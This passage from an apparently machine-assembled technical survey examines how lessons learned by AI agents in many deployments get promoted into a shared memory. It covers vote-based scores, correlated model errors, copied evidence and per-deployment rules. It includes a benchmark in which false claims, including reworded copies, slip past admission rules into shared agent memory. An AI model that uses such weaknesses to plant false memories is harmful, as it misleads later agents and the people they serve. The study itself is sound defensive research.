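A firm that hasn't collected those comparisons can follow a simpler rule and keep each lesson in the shop where it arose until it has worked again. Scientists repeat experiments for much the same reason, to guard against one-off results. How well the rule protects the firm depends mainly on how many confirmations it requires and whether they come from other shops.

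### Votes and a cautious score

In MemCo, the memory system that Liao and colleagues tested on simulated household robots, a program compares each lesson with what happened in each completed episode to collect votes for and against it. Suppose the lesson is that washing a dirty object at a basin makes it clean. An episode counts as a vote for the lesson if this worked and against it if it didn't. If the lesson is a warning about a failure, seeing the same failure again counts as a vote for it.

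Each episode counts as at most one vote on a lesson, so an agent that washes ten plates in one task doesn't produce ten confirmations. If the action worked at one point in the episode and failed at another, the vote usually counts against the lesson. The program then replaces local objects with roles and adds up the votes for all lessons that are now identical, whichever agent they came from.

The raw share of supporting votes would be a poor basis for promotion, because a single supporting vote gives 100%. Statisticians deal with this by calculating an interval, a range of plausible values for the true share. The familiar textbook interval doesn't help, however. As *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) explains for small sets of test results, its width can shrink to zero when every outcome is the same, as if a few identical observations had settled the question.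 The Wilson interval, published in 1927, stays wide until there is more evidence. MemCo uses its lower end as a cautious estimate. With n⁺ votes for a lesson, n⁻ against it and s votes in total,

W = [n⁺ + z²/2 − z√(n⁺n⁻/s + z²/4)] / (s + z²)

Liao and colleagues promote a lesson when W is at least 0.35. They set z to 1.645, which corresponds to 95% confidence that the true share is above W. If no votes go against the lesson, W simplifies to s/(s + z²), where z² is about 2.7.

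| Votes for | Votes against | W | Promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 0.43 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 0.36 | Yes |
| 43 | 57 | 0.35 | Yes |

Two supporting episodes are therefore enough. The program recalculates the score as votes come in, so a single contradiction removes a lesson that had only two votes. But with a lot of evidence, the rule can accept lessons that fail more often than they succeed, because it requires only that the true share is probably above 35%. If 43 of a fleet's first 100 cancellations earned store credit, the store-credit lesson would pass. In the earlier example, sharing that lesson raised the fleet's average only if more than two-thirds of the shops gave store credit.

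The 95% confidence level is also overstated for such small numbers. A lesson that is right in only 35% of episodes has a 12% chance of getting two supporting votes in a row, and an exact calculation would require three. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the Wilson bound is an approximation.

Both votes can come from the same deployment because the program records where each lesson came from but sets no minimum number of sources. Two successful episodes in one kitchen can therefore send a lesson to every bathroom. The confidence figure assumes that the votes are independent and equally likely to support the lesson. Liao and colleagues note that limiting each episode to one vote doesn't make these assumptions true.

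A vote also shows only that the lesson's prediction came true, so a lesson that describes what agents would have done anyway can get as many votes as a useful one.

*AECG* (2026) uses another cautious score, the estimated success rate minus one standard deviation, and assigns credit more strictly. If a task succeeds and nothing shows which memory was responsible, the system divides the credit among the memories it used. It counts a memory and a skill derived from it as one source.

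### Results in simulated rooms

Liao and colleagues tested the promotion rule in ALFWorld with the model Qwen3-32B. Four agents each practised on 100 tasks in one type of room: kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms or bathrooms. Each agent then attempted the same 147 test tasks from all four types, 77 in familiar layouts and 70 in new ones.

| Memory | Familiar layouts | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | 96.4% | 89.6% |
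| Shared only | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| Both | 97.4% | 97.9% |

In new layouts, adding the shared memory led to a net gain of 23 successes over 280 attempts. This is good evidence that procedures learned in one kind of room help in others.

The evidence that the Wilson rule chose the right procedures is much weaker. When Liao and colleagues promoted lessons by their raw share of supporting votes, with the same 0.35 threshold, the shared memory held 736 records. The Wilson rule cut it to 426 and raised success by 2.3 percentage points in familiar layouts (seven more successes in 308 attempts) and 1.4 points in new ones (four more in 280).

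Changing the threshold also made little difference. At 0.25, where one vote is enough, the memory held 735 records and the agents again succeeded in 97.9% of attempts in new layouts. At 0.50, where three votes are needed, it held 294 records and they succeeded in 97.5%. The 735 records probably overlap heavily with the 736 that the raw share admitted, but the agents succeeded four more times with the 735 in each kind of layout. Differences of that size could easily be chance.

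The threshold may have mattered so little because no place in the simulator has a rule that contradicts another place's, as is also true in AppWorld. A poorly supported lesson is therefore unlikely to do much harm, and the experiment can't show whether requiring two votes would keep a shop's returns policy out of the shared store of lessons.

### Testing changes overnight

SkillClaw, a system built by Ma and colleagues, decides whether to share a lesson by testing it rather than by counting votes. It collects all users' sessions and groups them by the skills the agents used. A model reads each group, looks for what separates the successes from the failures, and then revises the skill, writes a new one or changes nothing.

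Ma and colleagues compare grouping sessions by skill to an experiment, because the skill stays the same while users and tasks vary. Comparing sessions within a group can reveal where agents succeed with the skill, but not whether they would have succeeded without it, because every session in the group used it.

The nightly test provides a better comparison. SkillClaw runs the old and new versions of a skill on that day's tasks in users' idle environments. A model compares the outcomes, and the new version replaces the old one only if it does better.

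Ma and colleagues simulated eight users over six days on WildClawBench, a benchmark of long computer tasks. They report scores for four categories:

| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 34.6% |
| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% |
| Safety | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Some of these gains don't seem to come from better skills. In the safety category, SkillClaw accepted new or revised skills on each of the first three nights, but the score stayed at 24%. It rose to 32% after the fourth night, when the system only retested existing skills. The last four to five points of the search gain also followed a retest with no new skill. The table reports the score of the best set of skills so far, so a retest could raise a score by luck but not lower it.

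The gains in social interaction and creative work did follow a new or revised skill. The social interaction skill replaced a loose description of how to summarise a company's messages with an ordered procedure. The creative work skill included an instruction to check the folder that the benchmark uses for its input files.

### Better on which tasks?

That folder is a local fact, and it passed the nightly test because every simulated user had it. In a smaller test, one round of revision raised the success rate for saving a report from 28.3% to 100%. Ma and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to missing details about the environment, such as where to save the report or in what format. They prompt the model to preserve such details in shared skills.

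This works well as long as all users have the same set-up. If each shop in a fleet saved its reports somewhere different, the revised skill would pass a test in the shop it came from and fail in the rest. Better results on validation tasks show that a lesson helps with similar tasks in similar environments. They test whether the lesson applies more widely only if the tasks come from deployments that played no part in producing it.

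In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a validation result carries over to new conditions. Their agents traded in simulated markets and updated their skills after each of five practice episodes. They then tested the agents on new episodes, some similar to the practice and others with different opponents or with market information presented differently. One method, SkillOpt, saves an edit only if it raises the average score on cases drawn from the agent's practice. Under similar conditions, agents using SkillOpt's skills scored 0.76 points higher than an agent that learned nothing, but when conditions changed, they scored 0.27 points lower.

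In another experiment, Lin and colleagues generated many candidate skills and compared each one's validation result with its result on unseen episodes. The two agreed only about 56% of the time. Stricter acceptance rules halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but mainly because the system accepted fewer candidates, and it missed a better one in 16.5% of cases.

An average over validation tasks can also hide a serious local failure. In a test of SkillBoost, one candidate skill gained 1.7 points on average, but it gained 5.3 on the earlier tasks and lost 8.9 on the newest, where the market had started to behave differently. SkillBoost also limits the share of tasks that may get worse, so it rejected the candidate. A fleet could apply the same limit to shops, so that gains in many can't hide a large loss in a few.

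*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) makes such requirements statistical. A lesson has to pass three tests, each based on a pessimistic estimate: how much it improves performance on the target tasks, how often it fails on tasks chosen to refute it, and how much it harms existing abilities. All three tests become stricter as the number of candidates grows, because the best of many candidates often ranks first by luck. For the store-credit lesson, the support firm could choose the refuting tasks from shops it suspects have a different policy.

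### One proposal or two

Lin and colleagues also compared two memories that differ mainly in how much evidence they require. Both store rules that pair a market condition with a strategy. One memory activates a rule after a single episode suggests it, and the other does so only after two episodes have suggested the same strategy for the same condition. The episodes don't have to be profitable, so the second suggestion shows only that the agent reached the same conclusion twice.

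| Score relative to an agent without memory | One proposal | Two proposals |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes, similar conditions | −0.46 | −0.04 |
| New episodes, changed conditions | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Improvement after the market's behaviour reversed | +0.72 | −0.18 |

Waiting for a second proposal avoided most of the harm under similar conditions but produced almost no benefit. In the last row, the memory that needed one proposal seems to have adapted better, but no method's result in that test remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. That memory was also 0.63 points behind the agent without memory before the new evidence arrived and finished only 0.09 ahead, so much of its improvement was recovery from a bad start.

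A delay would still make sense, because agents saw only two episodes after the reversal and the stricter memory couldn't activate a replacement rule until the second was over. Requiring replication slows the correction of old lessons as well as the adoption of new ones, unless withdrawing a lesson takes less evidence than promoting it. The stricter memory does let an agent cancel a rule after one episode, and in MemCo one contradiction can remove a lesson.

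The requirement also holds back good lessons that rarely come up. A two-episode rule would have withheld the 144 lessons that Jayaram and colleagues' agent derived only once, although those lessons appeared to help. If a payment failure happens once a year at each shop, it could be a long time before a second episode confirms a lesson about it.

### Counting episodes and counting deployments

Suppose a large shop has cancelled 98 orders and given store credit each time, while a small shop has cancelled two and given refunds. If we count each episode as one vote, the store-credit lesson has 98 votes for and two against, and its Wilson score is 0.94. If we count each shop as one vote, the lesson has one for and one against, and its score is 0.12. The first score is useful for predicting the next cancellation if most of them will come from the large shop, but the second is much better for predicting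 what a third shop does.

The difference between the two counts depends on how alike the episodes in one shop are. If r is the correlation between two episodes from the same shop, then n episodes, spread evenly with m in each shop, are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. In the marble model, r equals 1/(1 + α). Take 100 episodes from five shops, 20 from each. For returns policies, where α might be 0.02, r is 0.98 and the 100 episodes are worth about five, one for each shop. For payment timeouts, with an α of 14, they are worth about 44. Counting episodes is therefore reasonable for lessons about timeouts but badly misleading for lessons about policy.

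An experiment by Lin and colleagues shows that repetition in one place can mislead. They ran one finished skill 50 times in each of two market episodes, comparing it each time with an agent that had learned nothing. The skill did better in 43 of 50 runs in the episode that resembled the agent's practice, but worse in 48 of 50 in the episode with changed conditions.

*PFedMA* (2026) measures replication by counting deployments. Its agents propose privacy rules, and a rule gains support when another client proposes a very similar one, but not when the same client proposes it again. Each client then compares the shared rule with its own and adopts the shared rule only if it scores higher locally. However, the system sets no minimum level of support, so a rule can become the shared one with support from only one other client.

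### How many agreeing deployments are enough

Suppose a firm tries a lesson in randomly chosen shops and promotes it only if it works in all of them. If the lesson is really a convention that 70% of shops follow, the chance that three shops all agree is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. The chance falls quickly with more shops if the convention is a minority one, but slowly if it is popular:

| Shops that follow the convention | 3 agree | 5 agree | 10 agree |
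|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

The shop where the lesson arose doesn't count as one of the three, because it was bound to agree. If it were counted, the lesson would be tested in only two other shops, and the convention that 70% of shops follow would pass 49% of the time.

The quality of the shared store also depends on the mix of candidates. If half of them are general lessons and half are conventions that 70% of shops follow, requiring three shops to agree would produce a store in which about a quarter of the lessons are conventions. Requiring ten would reduce that share to about 3%.

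To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of shops are exceptions, the firm needs to test 59 shops and find that all of them agree, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. In a fleet of two hundred, 51 would be enough, because the tested shops make up a large part of the fleet. But the firm also wants to know about future customers, and that still takes 59. If one shop disagrees, the firm has to test 93 in total.

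Most lessons don't need such a high standard. By the earlier calculation, sharing the store-credit lesson raises the fleet's average if fewer than a third of shops give refunds, and eight agreeing shops would establish that with 95% confidence. If a wrong refusal does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, the limit falls to one shop in 21, and the firm needs 62 agreeing shops. Two would be enough for the confirmation lesson, which only adds one tool call where it isn't needed. A single threshold for all lessons, such as MemCo's two votes, will be too strict for some and far too lenient for others.

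These figures assume that the firm can tell without error whether a lesson holds in a shop. One or two cancellations are usually enough to check a returns policy, but checking a lesson that raises success by a few points takes hundreds of episodes in each shop. If the test in each shop detects a real benefit 90% of the time, a lesson that helps everywhere has only a 0.2% chance of passing in all 59 shops. For lessons with small effects, it makes more sense to estimate the average effect and how much it varies between shops, as a hierarchical model does, than to require every shop to pass.

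A lesson that passes the replication requirement can still be wrong for the minority of shops that Hou worries about. If 5% of the two hundred shops are exceptions, that is ten shops.

The calculation also treats each shop as separate evidence, though several may have copied the same manual or shared note. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) compared promotion rules on 120 human-labelled candidate memories. When the rule counted every repetition, 44% of the memories it promoted had been labelled unsafe to promote automatically. Counting distinct sources instead lowered this only to 40%.

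## When agreement between deployments is not independent evidence

Counting distinct sources helped Qi and colleagues very little, partly because sources with different names can have the same origin. If ten shops report the same lesson, each may have discovered it separately. But the ten reports may also provide as little evidence as one, because nine shops may have copied the lesson from the tenth, all ten may use the same software, or copies of the same model may have jumped to the same conclusion in each shop.

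### What repeated observations are worth

By the previous section's formula, n episodes, m from each deployment, are worth this many independent ones, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between two episodes from the same deployment:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. It comes from the variance of an average. Averaging many measurements cancels out their unrelated errors but keeps any error they share.

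Suppose 30 episodes support a lesson, ten from each of three deployments, and ρ is 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the 30 episodes count as about 3.7 independent ones. A thousand episodes from each of the same three deployments would count as only 3.75, while adding ten episodes from a fourth deployment to the original 30 would raise the total to 4.9.

This calculation treats the deployments as unrelated. If they share a template, episodes from different deployments will be correlated too. If that correlation is 0.5, the 30 episodes provide only about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones.

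The formula describes how errors average out, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes about panels of AI models. It doesn't give the probability that a lesson is right, and even three independent shops can all be wrong.

### Lessons that agents have already read

Once a lesson is in the shared store, agents read it, follow it and may write it down again. Suppose the support firm promotes the ticket-summary lesson by mistake. In forty shops, agents read the lesson, post a summary and close the ticket. Every successful closure in these episodes follows a summary, so the model that extracts lessons records the summary as good practice. The lesson now has support from forty shops, even if none of them needed the summaries.

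Some promotion rules count evidence from agents that had already read the lesson. *CoMem* requires a minimum number of episodes in which an agent successfully retrieved the memory. In MemCo, as Liao and colleagues describe it, promoted lessons become available to other agents while the program is still collecting votes, so an agent that follows a shared lesson successfully can add another vote for it.

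These episodes still have some value. If a robot follows a shared lesson about washing and the cloth comes out clean, the lesson worked in that room, though the robot might have succeeded anyway. An agent that only repeats the lesson adds no evidence.

### The same model makes the same mistakes

The same model often runs a fleet's agents and writes their lessons. If it misinterprets a certain kind of failure, it will probably do so in every deployment where that failure occurs.

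Researchers have measured shared errors mainly between different models, which should have less in common than copies of one model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how the sentences in each pair relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous answers were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent voters of the same accuracy.

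Models also make correlated errors on other tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data for online shops. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

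With a correlation of 0.53, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1.9 independent votes. Copies of one model may make even more similar errors, though differences between the shops' data could reduce that similarity. Better models won't necessarily solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

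Ignoring these correlations can change a statistical conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which ten AI judges each assessed the same 100 pairs of answers, producing 1,000 votes. Treating every vote as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, but treating each pair as one observation gave only 1.52. A firm would make the same error if it asked ten copies of a model to review one episode and counted their agreement as ten independent confirmations.

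### Shared vendors, templates and defaults

Agents can also agree because they worked from the same material. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which human programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. They had AI coding agents write it from the original specification, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that had passed an entry test. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

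Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Another group of failures came from a rule about angles that the specification left ambiguous. The failures also overlapped across different agent systems. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

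A vendor's template can have the same effect on a fleet as that specification. Suppose forty shops installed the same vendor's order system and kept its default of giving store credit for cancellations. Their agents will all report the store-credit lesson because the vendor made one decision. If the correlation between these shops is 0.9, ten of them provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent shops.

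Whether the forty shops should count as one depends on the question. If the firm wants to know how many of its current customers give store credit, forty is the right number. If it wants to predict what a shop with another vendor's system does, it has seen little more than one case. *Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) similarly says of agents' memories that two records from one source can repeat each other for one question and complement each other for another.

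### A popular lesson that was wrong

Jayaram and colleagues at IBM found that one of the lessons their agent had derived most often was faulty. The apps in AppWorld return long lists in pages, and the agent has to request each page. The faulty guideline, which had a high support count, was to keep requesting pages until one held fewer items than the page limit.

This is good advice if the agent knows the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app's default was 5. When the first page had only five items, the agent concluded the list had ended and missed every later page. It failed a task it had passed without any guidelines.

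The researchers reworded the guideline by hand so that it required the agent to set the page limit itself and continue until a page came back empty. The agent then passed the task, and its completion rate on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%, a gain of only about four tasks out of 63, which is within the study's noise. The recovered task is better evidence for the new wording than the higher percentage, because the cause of the original failure is clear.

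A support count measures recurrence, or how often agents arrived at a lesson. Correctness is whether the advice is sound where it arose, and scope is where else it helps. A lesson can do well on one of these and badly on another:

| Lesson | Recurrence | Correctness | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first short page | High | Sound only if the agent knows the page limit | Tasks where the agent knows the limit |
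| Set the limit and stop at an empty page | Written once, by hand | Sound | Probably most software that returns lists in pages |
| Give store credit for cancellations | High in store-credit shops | Sound in those shops | Store-credit shops only |

In Jayaram and colleagues' study, the same model ran the agent, wrote the lessons and merged them, so a wrong assumption could affect all three steps. More episodes with that assumption would have raised the support count further, even though the paper describes support as a count of independent lessons. The researchers found the fault by comparing the agent's results with and without guidelines.

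### Auditing the evidence for a lesson

Qi and colleagues built GovMem, a program that checks whether the evidence for a proposed memory is independent before agents can share that memory. GovMem first collects observations with the same claim and a record of where each came from. It then groups observations that share a prompt, a tool, an earlier event or intermediate text, so that those in a group don't count as separate votes. Next, it looks for evidence against the claim and checks whether the claim fits the setting where agents would use it. Finally, it promotes the memory, rejects it or sends it to a person for review.

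Qi and colleagues first tested GovMem on artificial records that contained copied, outdated and misapplied claims. With a simple count of repetitions, 59.7% of the promoted memories were bad. Counting distinct sources was slightly worse, at 62.5%. GovMem reduced the share to 4.0% and still promoted 96% of the good memories. However, the researchers built these records around the signals that GovMem uses, so they were an easy test for it.

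The 120 human-labelled candidates from real records were a harder test. Labellers considered 67 of them safe to promote automatically.

| Promotion rule | Promoted | Unsafe among these | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every repetition | 120 | 53 | 0 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 | 45 |
| Review all dependent evidence | 61 | 2 | 59 |

GovMem promoted only one unsafe memory, but it left more than two-thirds of the candidates for people to check. The much simpler rule in the last row sends every candidate without independent evidence to a person and applies basic checks to the rest. It promoted 59 good memories, about twice as many as GovMem, and two unsafe ones.

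These results probably overstate how well both rules work. Labellers could call a memory safe only if its support was independent or explicitly verified, so a rule that tests for independence will match their labels partly by definition.

GovMem did much worse on records from two public coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Qi and colleagues selected 133 candidates for close review, including 72 that the audit had promoted and 11 that had passed a further verification check. Human reviewers judged none of them safe to promote automatically. The supposed verification was often just routine output from a testing tool or a list of files. The sample wasn't representative, but it shows that a memory can pass an independence test without containing anything worth reusing.

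### When a false claim enters the store

Qi and colleagues planned but did not run an experiment on how bad memories harm later agents. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what later agents do with such memories. One part of its Correlated Promotion Benchmark scores promotion rules on fixed examples, and the other runs live teams of agents.

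In the live part, six agents share a store for six rounds. They receive short invented documents, such as a report of who a fictional county board appointed as its head, and propose claims for the store. A rule decides which claims to admit. At the end, a separate agent answers a question using only the store. Li and colleagues wrote the documents, so they know which are false and which are copies. They compared eight rules on each of four models, using 100 set-ups per model.

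When the store contained one false claim and no competing true claim, the answering agent repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of cases. This is unsurprising because the agent was told to use only the store, whereas an agent in a real shop could also consult the shop's own policy. When the store also contained a true claim, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of cases and both answers in another 29%.

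Li and colleagues also tested what happens when agents read claims and write them back. They admitted every claim to the store and ran the same 60 set-ups with and without letting the six agents read it. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents proposed an average of 8.3 claims when they could read the store and 2.2 when they couldn't, so about three-quarters of their claims seem to have come from reading it. But the number of false claims that entered the store hardly changed, at 28 with access and 27 without.

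Reading the store therefore produced much more agreement but no more false claims. The greater danger for a fleet is that the extra agreement will give a false lesson enough supporters to pass a rule that counts them. Li and colleagues did not test this.

The answering agent's performance varied greatly between promotion rules. The ranges below cover the four models, and right answers are shown as a percentage of the set-ups that had a true answer.

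| Rule for admitting a claim | False answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority of cited sources | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Two independent sources | 11–18% | 17% |
| An authoritative source, not contradicted | 6–9% | 58–65% |

Requiring two independent sources blocked most false claims, but it blocked an even larger share of the true ones. Requiring an authoritative source worked best, but it depended entirely on how each document was labelled. When the researchers labelled a reworded copy of a false document as an official register entry, the answering agent gave the false answer 70% of the time.

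The rule that required two independent sources also failed when copies were reworded. It caught every word-for-word copy but admitted 72% of the false claims whose second source was a reworded copy. The simple review rule that had done so well on Qi and colleagues' labels admitted 78% of these claims, because in this test it had to recognise copies by their wording.

Li and colleagues then gave the two-source rule the true record of which documents were copies. It blocked all the copies, including copies of true claims. But when a false claim had an independent second source, the rule admitted it 95% of the time, because even a perfect record of copying shows only how many separate sources there are.

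The benchmark's claims are either true or false, so it doesn't directly test how widely a lesson applies. A lesson about store credit would be harder to judge, because each shop that reports it could be right about its own policy.

### Getting more independent evidence

A firm can start by logging which lessons each agent retrieves, which is more reliable than asking agents to report this themselves. Li and colleagues told their agents to declare any shared belief that a claim relied on, but the Qwen agents declared none for 78 claims. However, a retrieval log shows only what an agent read, not what influenced it.

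If the records are incomplete, a program can estimate which memories have a common origin. Lin and colleagues built a system called CAMA that sorts retrieved memories into groups that seem to rest on the same evidence, using any recorded links between them as a clue. It then calculates an effective number of sources,

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where each p is one group's share of the evidence. Extra copies don't increase a group's share. Five copies of one note and a single unrelated note therefore form two groups with a share of one-half each, and the formula gives two sources instead of six.

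Lin and colleagues tested CAMA on questions where copied memories outnumbered the evidence for the correct answer. On one benchmark, CAMA answered 71% of these questions correctly, compared with 34% for majority voting. CAMA's score fell to 48% without the grouping and to 63% without the recorded links. They made the copies by paraphrasing and summarising, and trained CAMA on similar material, so copies in a real fleet may be harder to recognise.

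With a retrieval log, the firm can also limit its count to rediscoveries by agents that hadn't read the lesson. This becomes harder as the lesson spreads and fewer such agents remain. Withholding the lesson from a random 10% of episodes, as suggested earlier, keeps some agents uninfluenced. The firm still needs results from agents that did receive the lesson, to compare the two groups, but it shouldn't count their restatements as new support. The number of restatements shouldn't influence other agents either. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) recommends that memory systems for groups of agents not present the number of agents stating a fact as evidence when their sources aren't independent.

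Copies of one model can make the same mistake even when they don't influence each other, so the firm might ask a different model to check the lesson. In *SynthAVE*, adding a judge from a new model family helped more than adding another prompt for the same family. But the ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* were equivalent to only 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

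Ron and colleagues found that combining programs helped despite their shared faults. Single programs failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on an average of 131. Much of this difference came from one very bad program, without which the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting removed that program's unusual errors, but the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. A second model is therefore most useful for catching mistakes that only the first one makes.

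Checking what happened is often better than asking another model for its opinion. If the payment system records whether each refund went through, the firm can use those records to measure the effect of the confirmation lesson, without relying on a model's account of the episode.

Finally, the firm can choose shops that have little in common. Three shops with different vendors, industries and owners may provide more independent evidence than ten shops built from one template, which in the earlier example were worth only 1.1 independent shops. None of these studies tests this approach on a fleet, and shops that look different can still share a payment provider or a manual. If a lesson works in all three shops, shared software or a shared template is a less likely explanation. If it fails in one, the firm knows the lesson doesn't apply everywhere, but still has to find out which difference between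 the shops caused the failure.

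## Rules that hold for some deployments and fail for others

Suppose 150 of the support firm's 200 shops give store credit when a customer cancels a shipped order, and the other 50 give refunds. Even if the 150 have different vendors and owners, so that their agreement is good independent evidence, the lesson that shops give store credit is still wrong for the other 50. The firm therefore has to record where the lesson holds as well as how many shops support it.

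Hou built FedWorld to handle rules that hold for some deployments and fail for others. It collects rules from many deployments and estimates where each one is valid. A deployment uses another's rule only if the rule seems to fit and the deployment has no reliable rule of its own.

### From events to rules

FedWorld's rules predict what an action will do. Suppose an agent cancels order 5512, which has already shipped, and the customer gets store credit. A program turns this event into an abstract rule with five parts: the state beforehand (shipped), the action (cancel), any further conditions, the effect (store credit) and any exceptions. The shop does not share the order number or the rest of the record.

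A rule's key consists of its state, action and conditions. If a refund shop cancels a shipped order, the resulting rule can have the same key as another shop's rule but a different effect, so a server can find the conflict by comparing effects. The server also has to detect when two differently worded rules describe the same event, and when one action name covers different conditions. It marks rules as matching, compatible, conflicting or unresolved, and only matching and compatible rules are candidates for use elsewhere.

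### Eligible deployments and four labels

The server then counts the deployments that support or contradict each rule. It divides by the number of eligible deployments, meaning those where the rule's precondition can occur:

support = supporting deployments / eligible deployments

contradiction = contradicting deployments / eligible deployments

If only 30 of the 200 shops sell gift cards and 24 of those 30 support a rule about gift cards, the rule's support is 80%. Dividing by all 200 shops would give 12%, because it would count the 170 shops where the rule can't apply as evidence against it.

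Hou chose the thresholds on validation data: at least three supporting deployments, support of at least 0.60 and contradiction of at most 0.10. The two shares need not add up to 1, because an eligible shop may not have encountered the case yet. A rule that meets all three thresholds is shared. A rule that the evidence supports only within a group of similar deployments is cluster-specific. A rule that only its source supports is private, and any other rule is unresolved. The server keeps unresolved rules in case more evidence arrives, but doesn't let other deployments act on them.

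In the support fleet, the labels might look like this:

| Rule | Eligible shops | Support | Contradict | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling before shipping gives a full refund | 200 | 150 | 6 | Shared |
| Cancelling a gift-card purchase returns the money to the card | 30 | 24 | 2 | Shared |
| Returning opened goods leads to a refusal | 200 | 40 | 160 | Cluster-specific (pharmacies) |
| Cancelling a bulk order incurs a fee | 60 | 1 | 0 | Private |
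| Cancelling after shipping gives store credit | 200 | 150 | 50 | Cluster-specific or unresolved |

The last rule can't be shared, because a quarter of the shops contradict it. If the firm knows which shops belong together, perhaps from a mixture model, the rule can be cluster-specific. Otherwise the rule stays unresolved. The count includes shops that aren't independent, so three shops that support a rule and share a template still count as three.

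### Local rules first

When an agent faces a case, FedWorld first searches the deployment's own stored rules. If it finds a reliable one, it uses it regardless of what other deployments report. Otherwise it looks for rules from other deployments whose labels permit their use, and ranks them by how closely they match the case, how specific their scope is and how consistent their evidence is. If none qualifies, it falls back on a weaker local prediction or abstains. If it abstains, a support agent could read the returns policy or ask a person.

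This order protects a refund shop that has its own rule, even if the server wrongly labels store credit as shared. But it also preserves local mistakes. On cases that local rules already covered, FedWorld scored the same as those rules alone, at 84.6% on one benchmark and 81.2% on the other. Pooling everything scored lower, at 82.1% and 77.4%.

The policy also covers only what a deployment has stored as a rule. An agent in a shop that gives refunds may have no rule about cancellations because it has always looked up the answer in the shop's returns policy. FedWorld could treat this as a gap and fill it with a rule to give store credit. The firm can prevent that by entering each shop's written policies as local rules.

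### How the minority fared

Hou tested FedWorld on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and on the household tasks of ALFWorld. The τ-bench test had 11 deployments, six with retail policies and five with airline policies. The ALFWorld test had 12 households in which the same action could have different effects. The scores show how often each method predicted an action's effect exactly:

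| Test cases | Local rules | All rules pooled | Pooled after alignment | FedWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, deployment differs from majority | 69.4% | 55.6% | 61.1% | 72.2% |
| τ-bench, deployment agrees with majority | 73.1% | 91.3% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| τ-bench, gaps in local rules | 71.2% | 79.4% | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| ALFWorld, deployment differs from majority | 65.3% | 43.1% | 49.3% | 68.1% |
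| ALFWorld, deployment agrees with majority | 70.4% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 92.2% |
| ALFWorld, gaps in local rules | 57.4% | 72.4% | 75.2% | 78.6% |

Naive pooling lowered the minority's score by 13.8 points on τ-bench and 22.2 in ALFWorld. More detailed records did not solve the problem. A system that searched every deployment's full records scored 58.3% and 45.8% on the same cases, well below local rules alone.

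FedWorld avoided this loss, but its lead over local rules in those cases is weak evidence of a benefit. The scores for deployments that differ from the majority are all consistent with test sets of 72 cases on τ-bench and 144 in ALFWorld. If those were the sizes, FedWorld got two more cases right than local rules did on τ-bench and four more in ALFWorld. The gains from filling gaps are much larger, at 12.4 and 21.2 points.

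Better predictions also led to better actions. Agents using FedWorld completed 62.4% of τ-bench tasks and 59.3% of household tasks, compared with 51.2% and 44.7% for agents using local rules, and they wasted fewer steps. Naive pooling also raised task success, to 54.8% and 48.6%, even though it made predictions worse for deployments that differed from the majority, so a firm that looked only at average task success would have concluded that pooling everything was safe.

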